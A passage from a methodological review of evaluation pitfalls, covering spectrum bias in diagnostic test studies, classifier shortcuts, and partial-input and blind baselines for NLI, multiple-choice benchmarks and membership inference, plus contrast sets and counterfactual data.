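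The second estimate is compatible with the first, but it is too imprecise to add much or to count as a replication. Rutjes and colleagues attribute their wider intervals to letting effects vary between meta-analyses, which the earlier analysis did not do. If the effect of a separate control group varies a lot from test to test, the interval of 2.0 to 4.5 is probably too narrow.

Another of their findings is more precise and goes the opposite way. Studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test reported lower accuracy than studies that selected them by symptoms, with an RDOR of 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9). Rutjes and colleagues speculate that doctors send the obvious cases straight to treatment and don't refer the obviously healthy, leaving the difficult cases to be tested. If so, the lower figure is right for referred patients but understates the test's accuracy for everyone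 with the symptoms.

### What "threefold" means

People often misread Lijmer's result. For instance, Pavlou and colleagues write that case-control designs tended to overestimate diagnostic performance "by threefold", without mentioning odds ratios in that passage. A reader could conclude that a test with a reported accuracy of 90% is really right about 30% of the time.

Tripling an odds ratio raises accuracy by much less than a factor of three. Suppose again that a test's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, which gives a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. If the ratio triples to 48 and sensitivity and specificity stay equal, each bracket in the formula becomes √48, or about 6.93, so both measures rise to 6.93/7.93, or about 0.87. The table applies the same conversion to the other results.

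| Design feature | Source | RDOR (95% interval) | What 0.80 would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control group | Lijmer and colleagues | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 0.87 (0.85 to 0.89) |
| Severe cases and healthy controls | Rutjes and colleagues | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 0.90 (0.76 to 0.96) |
| Data collected retrospectively | Rutjes and colleagues | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) | 0.83 (0.81 to 0.86) |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | Rutjes and colleagues | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | 0.83 (0.80 to 0.85) |
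| Patients selected by referral | Rutjes and colleagues | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | 0.74 (0.69 to 0.79) |

The size of the change depends on the starting point. A threefold increase would raise both sensitivity and specificity from 0.60 to 0.72 for a weak test, but only from 0.95 to 0.97 for a strong one. The increase may also come entirely from one measure. If sensitivity stayed at 0.80, specificity would have to rise from 0.80 to 0.92. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, as in the two-feature example, a rise from 0.80 to 0.87 on both measures corresponds to an AUROC rising from about 0.88 to 0.95.

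The effect is still large enough to matter. An increase from 0.80 to 0.87 cuts a test's errors by more than a third. If 10% of patients have the disease, the chance that a positive result is correct rises from 31% to 43%. A study that overstated accuracy by that much could well change whether doctors adopt the test.

Pavlou and colleagues also report a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for detecting ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was "14 times higher" in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without. This figure, too, makes sense only as a ratio of odds, because a scan that is right at least half the time in one group cannot be right 14 times as often in another.

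*The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy studies* (Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues, 2012) classified 95 meta-analyses, covering 976 studies, by whether they mixed study designs. Those that did had about three times the odds of reporting "good" accuracy as those that included only clinically relevant patients (odds ratio 3.07, interval 1.16 to 8.11). This result is easy to confuse with Lijmer's threefold figure, but it compares how often meta-analyses reported good accuracy and doesn't measure how much any test's sensitivity or specificity changed.

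### Separating the patients from everything else

Comparisons across studies cannot show how a test's results would change if only its controls changed, because studies with different designs also differ in other ways. A two-gate study may come earlier in a test's development and use different equipment or more experienced staff. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. One study that enrolled patients consecutively found a sensitivity of 70%, while others that did not reported 100%. Leaving out the difficult patients could explain the gap, but so could differences in the operators' skill.

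Regression can adjust only for differences that researchers recorded. Rutjes and colleagues adjusted for several design features at once, but had to drop two because more than half of the studies didn't report them. Even a perfect adjustment would yield an average over many tests, which is of little use for judging whether a particular test depends heavily on easy controls.

An experiment that varies only the severity of the cases avoids most of these problems. One example comes from American police forces, which train some officers as drug recognition experts to examine drivers and judge whether a drug has impaired them. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, describes a 1985 laboratory trial in which officers examined healthy young men who had taken known doses of various drugs. For every drug given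 at more than one dose, the officers were less accurate at spotting people who had taken the lower dose. The trial's headline accuracies came from high doses, three and six times the usual prescription.

The drugs and the examination stayed the same, so dose is the natural explanation. However, Kane reports only the direction of the effect, not its size. The trial also cannot establish how well officers detect impairment, because it counted anyone who had taken a drug as impaired, whether or not the dose would have affected their driving.

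Kane also describes a field study that had almost no contrast cases. Its 173 subjects were drivers whom other officers had already arrested and screened for signs of drugs, and 94% of them had drugs in their blood. The experts said all of them had taken drugs, so they were right 94% of the time. Kane points out that a coin toss would have done equally well, since 94% of the drivers for whom the coin came up "drugs" would also have had drugs in their blood. The sample contained too few sober drivers to show whether the experts could recognise one.

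The evidence from studies that changed the control group is weaker. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* (2015), a meta-analysis of a blood marker for sepsis, compared six trials that had healthy people among their controls with four that did not. In those four, all the controls had widespread inflammation without an infection, which a doctor could more easily mistake for sepsis. The pooled AUROC was 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92) with healthy people included and 0.85 (0.82 to 0.88) without them. The direction fits the mixture rule, since healthy people are presumably the easier controls. But the researchers called the two results similar and did not test the difference, and the comparison was again between different trials.

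### A case where the controls made little difference

The effect does not always appear. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, pooled nine studies of a test that looks for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria in samples from the spine, and found a diagnostic odds ratio of 213 (89 to 509). They were worried about spectrum bias, so they removed four studies that they judged to have control-group designs. The ratio rose to 280 (69 to 1,130), while sensitivity rose from 0.77 to 0.80 and specificity fell from 1.00 to 0.99.

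Ye and colleagues conclude that the control-group designs made no material difference. They may be right, but only five studies remained after four were excluded, and the interval is very wide. If those designs had tripled the odds ratio, the expected value without them would be about 71, which is still just inside the interval. The division between designs also looks uncertain, because the paper's table describes the participants in two of the excluded studies as people with suspected spinal tuberculosis, as would be expected in a study of a clinical population.

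The choice of controls should also have little effect on this particular test because it detects the bacterium's DNA. A patient with a different spinal disease should have no more tuberculosis DNA than a healthy person does. Specificity was at least 0.96 in all nine studies, so easier controls could have raised it only slightly. Many other tests detect the body's reaction to illness, which can be similar in several diseases, and healthy controls are likely to matter most for tests like these.

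The choice of reference standard mattered much more. When Ye and colleagues pooled six studies that used only a laboratory culture to decide who had tuberculosis, the odds ratio was 26, with a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.62. Cultures often miss tuberculosis in the spine because the samples contain few bacteria, so many of the apparent false positives were probably real cases that the culture had mislabeled. An evaluator who sees a score fall on a new dataset should check the labels before deciding that the old contrast cases were too easy.

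### Classifiers that recognised the hospital

Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. It comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). Zech's team trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept a third collection, from Indiana University, for external testing. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH.

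A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on the images from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without examining the lungs, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on images from the two sources. Networks could identify the source of an image more than 99.9% of the time.

Hospitals differ in many ways, so the drop in Indiana doesn't by itself prove that the network relied on which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they selected training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one. The tenfold difference improved the internal score but not the score in Indiana. This is better evidence than a comparison of published studies could provide, because the researchers changed the correlation between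 hospital and disease themselves.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups combined X-rays of infected patients from one collection with X-rays of other people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that classifiers trained on such data seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals. They had relied on features such as the text markers that technicians place on the images. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good score at a new hospital does not prove that a classifier is sound, because the same shortcut may work there. For instance, if two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, signs of the machine will predict disease at both.

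These results are several years old and are weak evidence of how accurate current image classifiers are. But the problem came from how researchers assembled the images, so a newer network trained on the same collections could use the same shortcut.

### When separate groups are defensible

Recruiting everyone suspected of having a disease can be impractical if few of them have it. Holtman and colleagues give the example of inflammatory bowel disease, which affects about 1% of children who see a family doctor with chronic gut symptoms. A study of 6,146 such children would include only about 61 with the disease. If the test found 49 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a fairly wide interval from 70% to 90%. To get this estimate, thousands of children without the disease would have to undergo the reference examination, which can be invasive.

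Holtman and colleagues accept two-gate studies as a cheap first step and for rare diseases, where stored samples may be the only practical source of cases. They add that a poor result in such a study can be a reason to stop, especially when the controls were healthy. A test that cannot tell very sick people from healthy ones is unlikely to do better with borderline patients. A good result is a reason to run a prospective study. The easy comparison is therefore useful mainly for discarding bad tests. The same reasoning applies to a fixed lie detector, but it is riskier for a capability of concern, because a failure may only mean that a particular probe could not extract the information.

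Replacing the healthy controls with patients whose conditions are most easily mistaken for the disease can create the opposite error. Holtman and colleagues note that if the controls have a disease that produces similar test results, the study will understate specificity. Suppose a test correctly gives a negative result for only 40% of people who have one such condition but not the disease, and for 95% of everyone else without the disease. If a tenth of the people without the disease have that condition, the specificity in practice is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. A study whose controls all had the condition would report 0.40, which is useful to know about those patients but far too low as an estimate for the clinic.

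Reviewers now assess these choices with quality checklists, most commonly QUADAS-2. They use it to judge the risk of bias in four areas: patient selection, the test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the examinations. For patient selection, they check whether the study enrolled a consecutive or random sample and whether it avoided a case-control design. They separately judge whether the patients match the people the review is about. A study can therefore have a low risk of bias and still raise concerns about applicability. For example, *Diagnosis of human brucellosis* (2024) raised such concerns about studies of this bacterial infection that used healthy people as controls.

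STARD, a checklist for researchers reporting their own studies, recommends describing the participants in detail, including how severe their disease was. Usher-Smith and colleagues also want studies to report results separately for subgroups, so that readers can see whether the test works on people like their own patients.

The checklists have not eliminated the problem. *Flash VEP-P2 latency delay in Alzheimer's disease and cognitive impairment* (2026) used a version of QUADAS for comparing tests and rated six of eight accuracy studies at high risk of bias in patient selection, mainly because they had not clearly recruited patients consecutively or at random. Of the 12 tuberculosis studies that Ye and colleagues assessed, five were at low risk in this area, two were at high risk, and five described their recruitment too vaguely to judge. A "high risk" rating also does not include an estimate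 of how far the published accuracy is from the truth, so a reader who needs a number still has to find a study that tested the right people.

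## Baselines that see only the surface cues

Zech and colleagues ranked chest X-rays for pneumonia using only the hospital each came from, and got an AUROC of 0.861. A baseline like this measures how well one can do with a surface cue alone, and researchers can build one for many kinds of dataset.

To build a partial-input baseline, researchers usually delete the part of each input that the task depends on, train a new classifier on what is left, and test it on held-out cases cut down in the same way. If the remaining part carries no information about the label, the classifier can't reliably beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. A model trained on whole inputs might fail on fragments simply because they are unfamiliar, so the classifier has to be a new one.

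### The hypothesis-only test

Two groups ran this check in 2018 on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that Gardner and colleagues later searched for biased words. For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so nobody should be able to work it out from the hypothesis alone.

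Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and pairs of adjacent words each one contained. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test hypotheses, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against a majority baseline of about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network instead and got 69.0% on SNLI.

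Poliak and colleagues then looked for the words that gave the labels away. For each word, they divided the number of times it appeared with a given label by the number of times it appeared at all:

| Label | Word | Share with that label | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely false | Nobody | 100% | 52 |
| Definitely false | sleeping | 88% | 108 |
| Definitely false | cat | 84% | 49 |
| Possibly true | tall | 93% | 44 |
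| Possibly true | because | 83% | 23 |
| Definitely true | instrument | 90% | 20 |
| Definitely true | least | 90% | 10 |

Most of these words can be explained by how people write when they are in a hurry. A worker can contradict a caption about almost any activity by saying that the person is asleep. Many of the photos showed dogs, so workers probably mentioned cats to contradict those captions. To write a true sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument", and to write a possibly true one they added a detail or a reason. The instructions may have encouraged the general words, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues also found that sentence length was a cue. Half of the possibly true hypotheses had nine or more words and punctuation marks, while 60% of the definitely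 true ones had seven or fewer.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and the hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset. In another dataset, researchers had created false hypotheses by swapping words automatically, which often produced ungrammatical sentences, and the model seems to have used bad grammar as a sign of falsehood. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found similar cues in sentence pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on another model's than on SNLI, so the models may well write in similar ways.

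A baseline can also score high by using knowledge of the world rather than surface cues. One of the ten datasets included hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which is true whatever the premise, and "The campaign was sentient", which is false. The hypothesis-only model got 86.6% on this dataset, more than the best published result for models that saw both sentences. Poliak and colleagues accept that this knowledge is part of understanding language, though the dataset was supposed to test something else.

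### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice benchmarks allow a similar test, in which a model sees the options without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. They put 5 to 25 worked examples in each prompt and did not train the models on these inputs. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than the majority baseline. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B picked the right option 58.5% of the time, about 33 percentage points above that baseline. Of the three benchmarks, only HellaSwag has right answers written by people and wrong answers written by a model, so LLaMA-2 70B may have been picking up on style.

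A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may have seen the test before. To check, Balepur and colleagues ran prompts that kept the question but left all four options blank or identical, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. These prompts rarely beat the majority baseline. The models might also have been inferring the missing question from the options. When asked to guess the question and then answer it, they did about as well as when they chose directly from the options. Balepur and colleagues examined 43 ARC items where LLaMA chose the right option this way and its guessed question had an answer among the options. In 42% of them, the guess meant the same as the original question.

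Removing part of the input is supposed to make a task impossible, but a capable model can sometimes reconstruct what is missing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 models that work through a problem before answering. Shown only the answer options, the models recalled facts and eliminated implausible answers, but they also used shallower tricks. One model chose the only option that was not a kitchen item, and it stopped succeeding when the researchers changed the correct answer to a kitchen item. Written reasoning may not accurately reflect how a model reached its answer, but in that case the change to the options is direct evidence of how it did. As models get better at reasoning, an options-only score will probably become a worse measure of how many surface cues a benchmark contains.

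WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions meant to indicate whether a model has knowledge that would help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studied whether filtering dangerous biology out of the training data makes open models safer, found that models scored about 50% on the biology questions when they saw only the answer options, where guessing would give 25%. Three models all chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if they had guessed independently. Those questions make a filtered model look more knowledgeable than it is, and so make the filtering look less effective. The researchers removed them and kept the other 868.

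The smaller set is better for judging the filter, but it could understate what an unfiltered model knows. The models may have answered some of the 405 removed questions from the answer choices alone because they knew enough biology to recognise the only sensible option.

### Predicting membership without the model

Membership inference attacks try to tell whether a text was in a language model's training data, normally by using the probability the model assigns to the text. The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts each successive word well, and treats a low loss as a sign that the text was in the training data. Another version subtracts the loss of a second model, the reference model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. A blind baseline uses only the text and never queries a model. If members and non-members came from a random split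 of one collection, a blind baseline would have an AUROC of about 0.5, because nothing in a text would show which group it was in.

Das and colleagues used very simple blind baselines. One extracted every date in a text and predicted "member" if they all fell before a cut-off. The others looked for words or short strings of characters that were more common in one group, using part of the data to find them and the rest for testing. For several datasets, the published measure was sensitivity at a strict threshold, one that wrongly flags only 1% or 5% of non-members:

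| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Sensitivity at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all years against one month | Sensitivity at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Sensitivity at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
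| LAION-MI | Sensitivity at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Sensitivity at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

In most of the datasets, members and non-members differ in date, as they do in WikiMIA. A narrower gap weakens this cue but does not remove it. In one dataset, the members were scientific papers posted in February 2023 and the non-members were papers from March 2023. GPT-4 came out in mid-March, and a large computer vision conference had its deadline that month. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from that conference's paper template.

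Other differences come from how the builders collected the texts. The Gutenberg dataset contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, a restriction meant to avoid a date cue. But Project Gutenberg, the online library that supplied the books, had added the members earlier than the non-members and had changed the format of its prefaces in between. For example, links that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". A baseline that read the first 1,000 characters of each book could exploit such details, and it identified 55.1% of the members. A baseline that used the text of the books without the formatting still identified 16.6%.

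In three rows of the table, the blind baseline beats the best attack by only a tiny margin, and most of the baselines had the advantage of training on labelled members and non-members, which many attacks do not use. On WikiMIA, though, the date rule alone caught 52.3% of members, which also beats the best attack. How far the baselines were above chance matters more than whether they beat the attacks. On a fair dataset, they would catch only about 1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The dataset with consecutive months looks the least contaminated, and the attack detected hardly any members there.

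### What happens on a random split

The baselines don't show whether the attacks depended on the differences in date. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by changing the non-members and keeping the model and the attacks the same. They used the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile has an official test set that the models did not train on, so its non-members come from the same sources as the members.

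With these non-members, five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters almost always had AUROCs below 0.6, except on GitHub code, where some reached about 0.7. On Wikipedia text, the best attack on the largest model scored 0.579. When Duan and colleagues replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the members, the same attack on the same model scored 0.796.

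None of the attacks uses dates, so the effect must be indirect. Newer articles contain new names and terms, which the model predicts less well. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in each non-member also appeared in the training data. The average was over 30% for ordinary Wikipedia non-members and 13.9% for the newer articles. They could produce the same effect without changing the dates by selecting non-members with little overlap, which raised one attack's AUROC on biomedical papers from 0.512 to 0.792. The attacks do detect that the model predicts text less well when it is unlike the training data, but that is not evidence that the model has memorized a particular document.

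Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the exact set-ups of the earlier studies that reported high scores, so they do not claim that dates explain the whole difference. They also point out that telling old text from new can be a useful task in its own right.

A score near 0.5 on a random split does not show that a model leaks nothing, because the attacks may be too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used an attack that needs much more computation because it trains many reference models to compare with the target. It worked on models with up to a billion parameters, though its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Attacks also do better when a model has seen each text many times. Duan and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of passes through the training data,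 and according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, attacks on fine-tuned models are much more effective than attacks on pretraining data.

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that the attacks work if one tests many documents together. This is plausible under the normal model used earlier for prompts. An AUROC of 0.55 for single documents corresponds to a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations between members and non-members. Averaging the scores of 100 independent documents makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the gap grows to about 1.8 standard deviations and the AUROC rises to about 0.90. But averaging strengthens surface cues in the same way, and would also raise a blind baseline from 0.55 to about 0.90. A difference in date or format that hardly matters for one document could therefore account for the whole result for a collection.

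Testing for exact membership may also be too narrow. Duan and colleagues replaced a single word or word fragment in texts that the model had trained on, and the attack then classified almost all of them as non-members. One changed word would make little difference to a company worried about a leaked memo. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) similarly notes that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the training text. The random split removes a large overestimate, but the attacks can still miss leaks that matter for privacy.

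Recent benchmarks try to make fair comparisons possible on more models. *CheckMIABench* (2026) takes a copy of a model saved partway through training and treats the examples it has already seen as members and those still to come as non-members. Because developers shuffle their training data, this split is random, and the benchmark runs blind baselines to check it. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo 2, whose training data is public. It matches members and non-members on three characteristics and searches the training data to make sure that the non-members are not in it, but strict filtering could make the non-members too unlike the members, as Duan and colleagues found when they selected for low overlap. The benchmark also includes a deliberately mismatched version, so that researchers can see how much an attack gains from the mismatch.

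### A strong baseline does not show what the full model does

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that saw both sentences relied on the cues in the hypothesis. They split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of the three models they tested got 93.4% of the easy examples right and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues and that the field had overestimated its progress.

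The drop is consistent with that, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as vague wording. A score of 72.7% on them is still good, because the hypothesis-only classifier got all of them wrong by construction, and a model that copied it would have scored 0%.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether a model relies on the hypothesis alone. They took SNLI examples that a simple baseline had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one example, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, which made it true that she was riding in a desert. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before. RoBERTa, a language model they had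 trained on the ordinary SNLI data, gave the new correct answer on about 73% of 300 edited examples. It was correct on only 42% of the edits that made a possibly true hypothesis definitely true.

So the model had learned to use the premise, even though the hypothesis alone was enough for 70% accuracy on the original test. The 21-point gap between the baseline's 70% and the full model's 91% therefore doesn't measure the full model's understanding, because the full model may use the premise on many examples that the baseline also gets right.

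This result covers one model and two closely related datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that models trained on whole inputs can still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data. Srikanth and Rudinger's conclusion still holds because they claim only that a strong baseline is a warning sign that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, not proof that it is.

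### A weak baseline does not clear a dataset

A baseline can also fail to find a cue that is there. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made this vivid by planting code words in SNLI. They put A, C or E in each premise and B, D or F in each hypothesis, and the combination gave the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
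|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so one word alone doesn't help predict the label. If the inputs contain only the code words, premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines both score one third, which is chance. A model that sees both words can get every example right without understanding any English.

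Feng and colleagues found a milder version in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only model got 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, correcting about 15% of its errors. For instance, the model correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction once it was given the premise's last noun, "camera", probably because children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras. They say no ordinary partial-input baseline would reveal this cue. Relying on it is not the inference SNLI was meant to test, though it may be a sensible way to guess about photographs.

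*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports cues of both kinds in the WMDP questions on computer security. The right option was often the longest, which an options-only baseline could exploit, though the researchers looked at only 28 questions. Another question asked about the purpose of the "max_len" setting in a piece of testing software, and the right answer was that it sets a maximum length. Anyone can guess this by comparing the question with the options, but a baseline given only the question or only the options would miss the cue.

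An average score can also hide a cue. The builders of LAION-MI, the image-and-caption dataset in the earlier table, trained a classifier to tell members' captions from non-members' and kept the examples where the two were hard to distinguish on average. Das and colleagues then found a few characters, including some Russian letters, that appeared almost only in members' captions. The non-members' captions had gone through translation software, which rarely or never produced those characters. Few captions contained them, so they would barely affect an AUROC, but they helped the blind baseline identify 8.9% of members at the strict threshold.

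A random split protects against cues that nobody has thought to look for, which no collection of baselines can do. Studies of membership can use one because a text can be in the training data or out of it without changing a word. Researchers can't randomly decide whether an existing prompt was written as a test, so studies of evaluation awareness have to rely more on baselines that use only features such as layout, and on experiments that change those features directly.

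## Edited and adversarially selected test cases

Srikanth and Rudinger edited SNLI premises so that the right answer changed but the cues in the hypothesis stayed. Other researchers have turned the idea into general methods for building test sets, and some keep only the cases an existing model gets wrong. The best-known results date from 2019 to 2021 and come from models far weaker than current ones, so they are now mainly evidence about the methods.

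### Contrast sets and consistency

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the people who build a dataset also edit some of its test cases by hand. They start from an ordinary test case, the pivot, and make small changes that usually alter the correct answer. The pivot and its edited versions form a contrast set.

Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary around a test case, which they call the pivot, as all cases less than a distance ε from it, together with their correct labels. A contrast set is a sample of these cases. Experts judge how to measure distance and which cases to sample. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it labels every case in it correctly.

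A small edit leaves most surface cues in place, so a classifier that follows them will get at least one version wrong.

One example comes from NLVR2, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The original sentence, which is true, says that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one image. Three edits each change one detail of the sentence, replacing the dogs with cats, two with three, or similar colours with different ones. A fourth edit keeps the sentence but replaces a photograph. Each edit makes the sentence false.

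Suppose a model gets the original and the three edited sentences right but still answers "true" after the photograph is changed. Its accuracy on the edited versions is 3/4, but its consistency score is zero because it got one version wrong. A model that always answered "true" would get the original right and all four edits wrong. Random guessing would average 50% on the edits but would get all five versions right only once in 32 attempts. Consistency therefore tends to be lower for larger sets and is not directly comparable with accuracy.

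Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each:

| Dataset | Task | Original cases | Edited cases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
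| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Quoref | Working out whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | How long, how often or when do events happen? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
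| DROP | Counting and arithmetic over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

All the figures are percentages, but the scoring rules differ across datasets, so the drops, which range from 4.6 to 25.7 points, are only roughly comparable.

Consistency is most useful for showing how a model's errors are distributed across the original and edited versions. The UD English row concerns sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", in which the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". An expert changed the ending to "with great urgency", so that the phrase belonged to "demanded". The parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, got both versions right in 17.3% of the 150 pairs. It therefore got at least one right in 64.7 + 46.0 − 17.3 = 93.4% of pairs, and exactly one right in 76.1%. With independent errors on the two versions, it would have got both right in about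 30% of pairs (0.647 × 0.460).

So the parser usually got one version right and the other wrong. Gardner and colleagues suggest that it chose an attachment from the verb, the noun and the preposition, without using the rest of the phrase. The same type of parser attached 95.7% of words correctly on a standard test. These errors are easy to miss in such an average because few sentences contain this kind of ambiguity.

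On BoolQ, by contrast, the model handled some passages reliably and did badly on the rest. Each pivot had almost five edited versions on average, so consistency would have been about 17% if the errors were independent, but it was 59%.

Edited cases could be harder for everyone, not only for models. To check, Gardner and colleagues took the tests themselves on four of the datasets, making sure that nobody answered items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb (the models lost 9.6), 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (4.6), 3.0 on ROPES (15.2) and 6.8 on Quoref (15.1). Greater difficulty might explain a good part of the models' drop on Quoref but very little of it on IMDb. The testers were language researchers who knew what the edits were for, so they may have done better than other people would.

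Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set has only "negative predictive power". It can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right, because experts can try only a few of the possible edits. They add that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

### Edits that bring in new cues

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers rewrite film reviews to reverse their verdict without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers trained classifiers on about 1,700 original reviews, their revised versions, or both, and tested them on 488 other reviews in original and revised form. One classifier used the words in a review but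 ignored their order. Another was BERT, a 2018 language model already trained on a large amount of text.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revised versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | Original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Words only | Revised | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Words only | Both | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | Original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | Revised | 80.4% | 90.8% |
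| BERT | Both | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The word-based classifier had learned, among other things, that "horror" predicts a bad review and "romantic" a good one. The workers left such words alone when they reversed a review, so a bad review of a horror film still contained "horror" after they had turned it into a good one. Training on both versions removes the association, because each genre word then appears equally often in good and bad reviews. Adding more original reviews does not have this effect. The word-based classifier still got only 54.3% of the revised reviews right when it was trained on 3,400 original ones.

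The revised reviews also contain cues, though. Without them, a classifier trained on the revised reviews should do well on the originals, but the word-based classifier's accuracy fell from 91.2% on revised reviews to 58.3% on originals. One reason is that reversing the verdicts also reverses the cues, so that "horror" predicts a good review in the revised set. The workers also often inserted words such as "great", "best" and "amazing" to make a review positive. BERT distinguished original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

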